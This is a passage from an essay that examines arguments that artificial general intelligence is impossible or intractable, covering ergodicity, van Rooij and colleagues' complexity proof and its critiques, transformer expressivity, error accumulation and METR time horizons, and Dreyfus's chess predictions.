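Ergodicity is the most mathematical part of the argument. Suppose that a quantity *X* varies over time. Its time average is what someone would get by following one case for a very long time. Its ensemble average, E[*X*], is what they would get by looking at a very large number of cases at once. The process is ergodic with respect to *X* if the two agree:

(1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows without limit.

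Formally, a system is ergodic if every set of states that it never enters or leaves has probability 0 or 1. This means that its possible states do not divide into separate regions, each with some chance of containing the system forever. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the two averages then agree, apart from exceptions with zero probability.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round:

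½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a player who wins one round and loses one has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum. The typical growth factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

The gap grows quickly. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average across all players should be about $13,000. Someone who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends with about 52 cents, and only about one player in seven finishes ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

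The gamble shows that an average over many people can be badly wrong about most of them. But two numbers and a coin describe this non-ergodic process completely, and one short calculation gives both the average and a typical player's result. The gamble therefore doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. Their argument then depends on the claim that people and their surroundings have too few recurring patterns to model, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

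### Training data and new situations

Landgrebe and Smith apply ergodicity to machine learning. Training adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the program's answer is. Developers want a low average error on the cases the program will handle in use. The training error reliably estimates that average only if the training cases and the cases in use come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases in use will always include some from outside the training distribution. They conclude that doing well in training never guarantees that a program will do well in use. They object to the universal approximation theorem on the same grounds.

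Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives a good example of the problem. Engineers can train self-driving cars on records of traffic, but once there are many such cars, their behaviour may change the traffic so that the old records no longer describe it.

This is a real difficulty, but it is different from non-ergodicity. Suppose half the coins in a drawer land heads 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, and someone picks one at random and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic, because the average over all the coins is 50 per cent but no single coin's record settles there. Because the distribution never changes, a program trained on the records of many such coins could still learn to recognise from a few hundred tosses which kind it had, and then predict as well as anyone could.

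The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a machine will fail. A person who learned to drive in Spain has no statistical guarantee about driving in Norway, but will probably manage. To show that machines can't do the same, Landgrebe and Smith need evidence about how well machines cope with change, which the formula for training error does not measure.

Landgrebe and Smith had already made one fairly definite claim of this kind. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that machine learning had worked for translation but that nobody could extend it "to cope with human dialogue". Chatbots built by machine learning now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The claim can still be defended only because the paper was about mastering dialogue "in its full generality", a standard that defenders can set very high.

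### Objections to Deutsch's principle

Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody has proved this principle and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or highly idealised settings. These objections are fair and weaken one argument for the possibility of AGI, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that AGI is impossible.

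Their next objection concerns what a simulation would need. In quantum mechanics, a system cut off from its surroundings changes over a time *t* according to the operator

*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*),

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, including the interactions between its parts. To use the formula on a brain, someone would have to know *H* and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles. They would also need to describe the surroundings, because a brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody can measure all this, so the objection succeeds against any plan to copy a particular brain particle by particle. It has no force against a machine of a different design.

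Finally, they object that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory, one of the many courses of events that a non-ergodic system might follow, and could not predict an open environment. But any actual person's life is also a single course of events, and people can't predict an open environment either. If the simulation responded to each situation as that person would, it would be just as intelligent by any test of behaviour. The objection would matter only if AGI had to forecast perfectly.

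### Copying a brain or matching its abilities

The most common criticism is that engineers don't have to model the brain. The journal *Cosmos + Taxis* printed a symposium on the book, with a reply by Landgrebe and Smith, in issue 12:5+6. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, contributed *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), which distinguishes simulating a system (giving the same outputs for the same inputs) from emulating it (also getting them in the same way). He argues that AGI needs at most a simulation, which only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability and doesn't have to match any particular person. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

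Rapaport also thinks that the book sets too high a standard of accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that would replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable. A car that has fewer serious accidents than people do is a better driver, even if it sometimes crashes in ways that people would not.

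Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever required a perfect emulation. They say that nobody knows how to model a complex system well enough to reproduce its intelligence at any level of accuracy. Their example is a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food and masters it without trial and error. This answers the objection that they demanded perfection, but they still assume that the way to build something as clever as a parrot is to model the parrot.

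In the 2026 paper they support that assumption by arguing that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, because even a partial disturbance, such as the effect of a drug, can impair the brain. But this shows only that the brain depends on its own parts. A bird can't fly with a damaged wing, but aeroplanes fly without muscles or feathers, and calculators do arithmetic without a model of a brain.

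Landgrebe and Smith can answer that arithmetic is a narrow task with fixed rules, whereas they define the most basic kind of intelligence as the ability to adapt to new situations. This difference is a reason to expect general intelligence to be harder to reproduce than arithmetic, but not to think that only a copy of the brain could have it.

Simon makes a related distinction using hurricanes. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy one person's mind accurately but possible to make a new system with human-level intelligence. An inaccurate copy would be a serious problem for someone who hoped to survive death as a computer program, but much less of a problem for someone who wanted a machine that could do a person's job.

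### Building what nobody can predict

Landgrebe and Smith believe that engineers can make a device to meet given requirements only if they have a model that predicts how it will behave. Saba, who otherwise finds much of the book convincing, cites John McCarthy's observation that people can build systems they don't understand. For example, a programmer can write a program that changes itself while it runs, even if no mathematical method can predict what it will do. Rapaport points out that people built steam engines even though turbulence can't be calculated exactly.

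Landgrebe and Smith concede that the way engineers test a machine need not be mathematical, and they mention that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres. The developers of a neural network also cannot calculate beforehand everything it will be able to do, so they train it, test it and change it. If testing can replace prediction for tyres, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why it could never do so for intelligence.

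The book also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what engineers know. Every computer program is a combination of a few basic computable functions. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a program is always a model of a logic system, even when someone uses it to approximate a complex system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. For example, a paper map is flat, but its contour lines can show how high a mountain is.

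He also thinks programs can be complex. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours, but people generally have to run a pattern to find out what it will do. Neural networks also have some of the seven features, at least during training. Their internal connections change, small differences can lead them to develop differently, and they can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the rest.

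Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program's output may resemble that of a complex system in some respects without the program being a complex system. They say the same of ChatGPT and human intelligence. This may be right, but nobody has shown that a machine needs all seven features to have the necessary abilities.

They also insist that any device people engineer, including those not yet invented, will be a logic system. Like Lucas's definition of a machine, this risks settling the question by definition. Simon's hardest example for them to answer is the neural organoid, a small assembly of living nerve cells that researchers can program. It has the biological complexity they say machines lack, although it is not a digital computer.

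Evolution is another counterexample to the idea that making an intelligent system requires a model of one, since it produced brains without any models. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people cannot engineer a similar process because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. But programmers already use random variation and selection to improve programs without needing a complete theory of natural evolution.

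### How people cope without good forecasts

People live among non-ergodic systems and survive, so critics ask why a machine could not do the same. Simon poses a dilemma about what it means to cope. If coping means doing as well as accurate models of hurricanes and stock markets would allow, people don't cope, because hurricanes and crashes regularly surprise them. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, people do cope, but a machine can use approximations too. The best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models.

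Landgrebe and Smith say that they never argued quite as Simon describes, and that the mistake is to think of the human brain as a kind of computer. In the 2026 paper they write that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the brain can respond to them suitably "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence.

Naming the ability doesn't explain why only brains could have it. If people respond well without an accurate model of their surroundings, then responding well doesn't require one. A thermostat, to take a very simple example, keeps a room warm through unpredictable weather by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. A computer can follow the same rule with no model of the weather.

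Landgrebe and Smith's argument uses the word "model" in two senses. In the premise that computers can only run models, a model is a definite procedure, but in the premise that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, it is an accurate description of that system. A procedure for dealing with a system does not have to describe it accurately, so the conclusion does not follow unless Landgrebe and Smith can also show that no procedure would work well enough.

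Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a thermostat deals with one kind of change, which its designer foresaw, whereas people deal with changes that nobody foresaw. Experiments can partly settle whether a program can do the same. They predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. Taken literally, this has already proved false, because most long requests that people type to a chatbot are sequences that nobody has written before, and chatbots answer many of them well. Landgrebe and Smith may mean sequences that are new in some deeper way, but then they need to specify what counts as new before anyone runs the test.

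### Impossible, or impossible to find out

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say both that AGI is mathematically impossible and that a complex system's behaviour need not be uncomputable "once known". They accept that computers might in principle simulate a brain, and say this is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Being unable to obtain a model is a much weaker barrier than the halting problem, because on their account a computer could run the right model of a brain if someone supplied it.

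Rapaport had already complained that Landgrebe and Smith's book uses "cannot" ambiguously. It could mean that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, which he calls the epistemic sense, or that no mathematics ever could, which he calls the logical sense. The book defines mathematical impossibility in the logical sense and gives the halting problem as an example, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof about complex systems, only evidence that existing methods fail. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport replies that such a machine would contradict known laws of physics, while they have shown only that AGI would be extremely difficult.

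Smith's description of the obstacle supports this reading. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming it would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." In the book, he and Landgrebe cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their view that no such revolution will come. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined the calculus either. Saba makes the same point by remarking that "never" is a very long time.

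Landgrebe and Smith reply that the limit lies in human beings. They think that human mathematical ability probably has a biological basis and can deal only with regularities. The 2026 paper extends this to models that people develop with the help of optimisation programs, including large language models. If they are right, no amount of time, money or skill would enable people to model a mind. This would still limit what people can discover rather than what computers can do.

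Kalai's conjecture that the right program may be too hard to find describes a similar barrier, but mathematicians could at least try to state that conjecture exactly and prove it. Landgrebe and Smith rely instead on past failures to model complex systems and on their judgement of what human mathematics can achieve. Past failures are good evidence of a serious practical difficulty, but they do not show that it is permanent. Even if people could never model the brain, they might still build AGI another way, such as by training a machine and testing what it can do.

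## The claim that human-like intelligence is computationally intractable

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible but have no proof like the one for the halting problem. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues claim to have proved that using machine learning to find a program that behaves as people do is intractable, which means that no feasible amount of time or data would be enough. This is a weaker claim than impossibility but would matter almost as much in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so such a program would exist.

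Cheaper computing reduces the kind of expense Dennett had in mind, but it helps little when the work grows exponentially. If the work doubles with every extra binary digit in the description of a situation, a computer a thousand times faster can handle descriptions only ten digits longer. Van Rooij and colleagues quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

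### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine by training it on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a person's behaviour *b* in it. A string of *n* binary digits describes the situation, and another string describes the behaviour. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*, which represents how people behave. For each situation, a set *B*ₛ contains the human-like behaviours among all possible behaviours *B*.

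Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is what that probability would be if the program chose a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above that. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

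This is a very low standard. Suppose that a situation allows 1,000 behaviours and that ten of them are human-like. A random choice is then right 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program has to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of producing such a program. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under these conditions, real engineers must face a harder problem, because they have worse data and higher ambitions.

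### The proof

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program, no longer than a given limit, gives the right label every time.
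2. No program within that limit does better than guessing, except by a negligible amount.

The task is to decide which. This can be hard even though the two cases are so different. Suppose, for example, that each label is one digit of an encrypted version of the string. Anyone who has the key can write a short program that gives every label correctly, but if the cipher is good, the labels look like coin tosses to everyone else. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

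The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find one that clearly beats guessing. If no program beats guessing, M cannot find one. So the best score reveals which case is true.
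5. M therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist.

The last step assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues reject the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. They call any system that companies build in the next few decades a "decoy", because it may look human in casual tests but will behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They say that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because a fast way to make and join the parts would also be a fast way to make the whole. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning, though they allow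 in a footnote that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the proof fails at its second step. Guerzhoy points out that Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, whereas those in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on ciphers. Giving it a cipher would then reveal nothing, and the contradiction in the fifth step would disappear.

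The proof does work if M has to learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, which is the condition stated in the appendix to the original paper. But the theorem is then about a universal learner, and it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also establish that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Guerzhoy avoids this reply with a simpler example, learning to sort pictures by whether their average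 brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for pictures of any size, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

One possible answer from van Rooij and colleagues is that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from them efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but Guerzhoy replies that it excludes very little. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regular structure, but a distribution that a computer can sample efficiently need not resemble either.

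The other answer is that people are so versatile that their behaviour includes nearly every pattern. The original paper says that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper because their memories are limited. Learning becomes easier if the training examples include the written working, and the task becomes unnatural if they leave it out. For example, a machine can't learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but neither can other people, so this failure would not make the machine less human-like.

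In their later article, van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion without discussing this objection. The objection seems to me to defeat the proof as a result about AGI, although the theorem about universal learners still holds. Guerzhoy thinks a proof that human behaviour is easy or hard to learn would need an exact mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy.

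### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case, so particular cases may still be easy. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its variables is NP-hard in general, but a simple method gives the answer quickly if every clause mentions at most two variables. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Checking every route would have taken far too long, so they used the structure of that particular problem.

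Complexity theory has some practical bearing on the limits of AI, contrary to the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, which concludes that it has none because its results mainly concern fully general solutions. Ciphers, for example, are hard to break in typical cases as well as in the worst ones, because their designers remove every pattern that an attacker could use. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, but ciphers remain unbroken. Methods can therefore work well on many useful tasks without making the hardest problems any easier.

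Whether a learner succeeds depends on how well its built-in assumptions (its inductive bias) suit the data. Mathematicians have proved that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, but nobody has to solve all possible problems. A convolutional neural network, for example, looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This assumption suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere, but is useless for ciphers. Engineers may never find a bias that suits all human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that finding one is impossible.

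### How infants and evolution manage

The most obvious objection to the claim that learning to behave like a person is intractable is that nearly all infants do it. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then an infant's brain carries out a learning procedure that turns a few years of experience into human behaviour. So at least one feasible method works on the relevant distribution. That method would fail on a good cipher, but people fail on it too, so a machine could do the same and still behave like a person.

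A defender can reply that evolution gave infants brains that already suit the world they have to learn about, and that an engineer would have to find an equally good starting point. This is fair, but it moves the difficulty from learning to finding the right learner, as in Kalai's conjecture about finding the right program, and the theorem does not cover the search for a learner.

Evolution could not have completed an exponential search by trying every possibility. Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived on Earth. Even if each had tested a different design, together they would have covered every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices. Either evolution was extraordinarily lucky, or it could build on partial successes, such as a slightly better eye or memory.

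*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) presents a similar dilemma. Suppose the Earth is a physical system and producing creatures with human language is intractable if P and NP are different. Then either P equals NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps the only one of a vast number of planets with such creatures. Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe that P equals NP, though few experts believe that it does. Rejecting the assumption that producing such creatures was intractable is easier still.

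Van Rooij and colleagues have one good answer to the argument from evolution. Dr. Ingenia has to match the way people already behave, whereas evolution had no target to match. It produced some intelligent animals, and we call their behaviour human because we are those animals. Evolution therefore never solved Dr. Ingenia's problem. But an engineer who only wants a machine that can do people's work doesn't have to solve it either.

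Training a language model may resemble evolution and childhood combined. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use Dennett's account of evolution to argue that it is closer to very fast evolution than to learning. This would help explain why models need so much text. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, estimated that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 150,000 times as many. The gap shows that current training is inefficient compared with childhood, but training on trillions of tokens was still feasible, so the gap does not show that the task is intractable.

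### What a transformer can compute

Other sceptics make claims about particular designs. Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models into claims that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. He finds that many of the arguments are about learning, whatever their wording. Claims about representation are the easiest to study mathematically, because they depend only on how the network works.

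Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer passes the tokens of a text through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at the same time. One pass produces one new token. A harder question does not get more layers, so the number of sequential steps in a single pass is fixed.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, a single pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can compute these functions with a number of components that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class includes multiplying two numbers and sorting a list.

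The complexity class TC⁰, which contains the problems a transformer can solve in one pass, probably excludes some tasks that people find simple, such as tracking five cups while someone keeps swapping them. A person follows the swaps one at a time and remembers the current order. A transformer that must answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. It may succeed with short lists of swaps, but if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no single transformer can succeed with lists of every length.

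The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results. After each swap it writes the new order of the cups, and on the next pass it reads that order and applies one more swap. Each pass is easy, and the number of passes can grow with the list. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Developers now train many models to write out their working at length before they answer.

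The second result removes the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers. It doesn't guarantee that training will find a network that uses the written steps correctly, and a real model can refer back to only a limited amount of text. But a network that can't do a task in one pass can sometimes do it in a thousand, so a theorem about a single pass is a poor guide to what a complete system can do, and an even poorer guide to what machines with a different design can do.

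### Errors that accumulate

Writing more steps creates more opportunities for mistakes. In talks in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used this to argue that models that write one token at a time could not become reliable without a major redesign. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then the probability of getting through *n* steps is

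*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a process of 100 steps finishes without an error 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps does so about once in 23,000 attempts.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. If the system catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and 100 steps succeed 90 per cent of the time. The chance of success still declines exponentially, to 37 per cent at 1,000 steps, but the system can now take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

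Reliable checks along the way help much more. Suppose the 1,000 steps are divided into ten stages of 100, and a test shows whether each stage is correct. At the original error rate of 1 per cent, a stage succeeds 37 per cent of the time, so the system needs an average of about 2.7 attempts per stage, or 27 stage attempts in all. Without the tests, it would have to attempt all 1,000 steps about 23,000 times on average. Testing every 100 steps makes the expected amount of work grow in proportion to the length of the job instead of exponentially.

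Some kinds of work come with good tests. A programmer can run the code, and a proof checker can examine each step of a proof. Factual questions are harder. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a language model as a set of components that compete to shape the answer. He proves that when the components contest the same fact, no way of combining them can do all of the following:

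- report what they know truthfully;
- avoid more confidence than their knowledge supports;
- keep every relevant component contributing;
- give the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

If a model's training data cover the start of some trade talks but not their outcome, a user who asks about the outcome may get an invented agreement or a truthful but unsatisfying reply. Karpowicz says that his theorems are conditional and do not imply that every model or every query must fail. He also argues that a model cannot guarantee by itself that its answers are true, but that a separate check can sometimes establish whether an answer goes beyond the given evidence. The limit therefore applies to a model working alone, and an engineer can add a source of evidence and a checker.

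### METR's time horizons

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete gives some idea of how much errors accumulate in practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take much less time or much more.

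"Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon.

These numbers are uncertain. A correction in METR's "Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results" (March 2026) lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few tasks long enough to test them. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit. METR published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but did not consider it robust either.

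The philosopher Toby Ord connected such measurements with LeCun's formula in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that a model might have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. On that assumption, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes implies about an 18 per cent chance of failing in each minute, while a horizon of 16 hours implies about 0.07 per cent. Errors may still accumulate as LeCun described, but at a rate about 250 times lower.

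Under the same assumption, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. The 14-minute figure matters more for jobs where failure has serious consequences and nobody can check the result. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, so a model may do worse at work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

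The growth in time horizons is strong evidence against the view that accumulating errors limit language models to short tasks, but much weaker evidence about the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. Their *n* measures how complicated a situation is to describe, not how long a task takes, and METR does not test whether models behave like people. Developers also used far more computing power over the same period, so longer horizons don't show that further progress will require a feasible amount of it.

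LeCun never treated the problem as a limit on all machines. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different design, in which a machine learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. Guerzhoy interprets LeCun's criticism of language models as being about whether training on text would produce such a model, since a large enough network could represent one. If LeCun is right, developers will have to change the design or the training data, and they can do both with digital computers.

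## What machine performance shows about claimed barriers

Van Rooij and LeCun both made claims about what certain machines would fail to do, and anyone can compare those claims with what machines have done since. If someone claims that no digital computer can do a task, whatever its program and however long it runs, a single computer that does the task refutes the claim. A failure doesn't prove the claim, because a computer may fail for lack of memory or data, or because nobody has found a good method yet. Someone who thinks the task is merely difficult expects such failures too.

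### Successes, failures and proofs

Failure to solve a task is stronger evidence of a barrier when researchers would probably have succeeded without one. Suppose someone thinks a task is equally likely to face a barrier or to be merely difficult. If researchers had only a 10 per cent chance of solving a merely difficult task by now, their failure raises the probability of a barrier from 50 to about 53 per cent. If they had a 90 per cent chance, it raises the probability to about 91 per cent. Early failures were therefore weak evidence, because researchers using small computers had little chance of success even without a barrier. Even failure after an enormous effort leaves some doubt.

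An obstacle looks practical if a machine's score keeps rising as developers add memory, data or computing power. If the score stays flat through a thousandfold increase in these resources, the method probably has a limit, though a different method may not.

Only a proof can establish a barrier outright, and it covers only the machines it describes. One famous example concerns the perceptron, an early neural network. The simplest kind takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* is greater than a threshold *t*, and otherwise 0. No choice of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *t* makes it output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 in the other cases:

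- When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
- When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*.
- Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*. When both inputs are 1, the perceptron therefore outputs 1 instead of 0.

Training can't overcome this limit on one-layer perceptrons, but adding another layer of units can. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published results of this kind in 1969. In Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman blamed a proof about one-layer perceptrons for the "AI Winter", a long slump in interest and funding. The proof was correct, but it didn't justify giving up on networks with more layers.

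A machine's success counts against a claimed barrier only if the machine belongs to the class the claim covers and did not have the answers beforehand. Even then, the success shows only what the machine can do, so test scores cannot settle claims about inner experience.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to draw testable predictions from Searle's Chinese room. They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including a statement that something is impossible. One was that programs which only manipulate labelled symbols would not succeed, and they judged it correct. Another was that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to build a machine that passes the Turing test than an equally good team using ordinary programming. They thought it was too early to judge that one. Ordinary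 digital computers have since learned to hold conversations, which counts somewhat against the second prediction, though the two approaches have not had equal resources. Searle could accept either result, because he put no limit on how well a computer might perform.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus replied in 1965 that chess programs had hardly improved since one beat a beginner in 1956, and wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." In October 1960, the program Simon helped write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

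In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game that Papert arranged. The program was not strong. According to *MacHack Attack*, it had drawn one game and lost four in its first tournament, and its provisional rating was 1239, in the low Class D. Dreyfus was no expert either, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur.

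A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. He protested that he was stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. The wording supports him, since "still" and the present tense mean "not yet".

Other passages in the same paper go further. A chess program has to judge whether a piece is in danger, which depends on much of the rest of the position. Dreyfus argued that a program with ever more refined definitions of terms like "in danger" would end up in a loop, because each definition would depend on the others. Its limits would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He put chess and go in a class of activities "amenable to only a small extent" to digital computers, and thought that significant progress would need an entirely different kind of computer. One press report, reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer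 Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, took him to mean that computers "can't, and won't" do what Simon had predicted. Dreyfus had said only that computers could not yet play amateur chess, but he came close to saying that digital computers would never play good chess.

Mac Hack's victory showed that the "not yet" claim was no longer true. It did not clearly refute the stronger claim, which allowed for some limited success. In his 1968 memo, which The Daily Papert reproduces, Papert argued that if Mac Hack was not a significant development, the limit lay beyond ordinary human play, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary competence were not deluding themselves. If it was significant, he argued, Dreyfus had used an unreliable method to find the limit. Dreyfus had written that "the boundary is near" without saying where.

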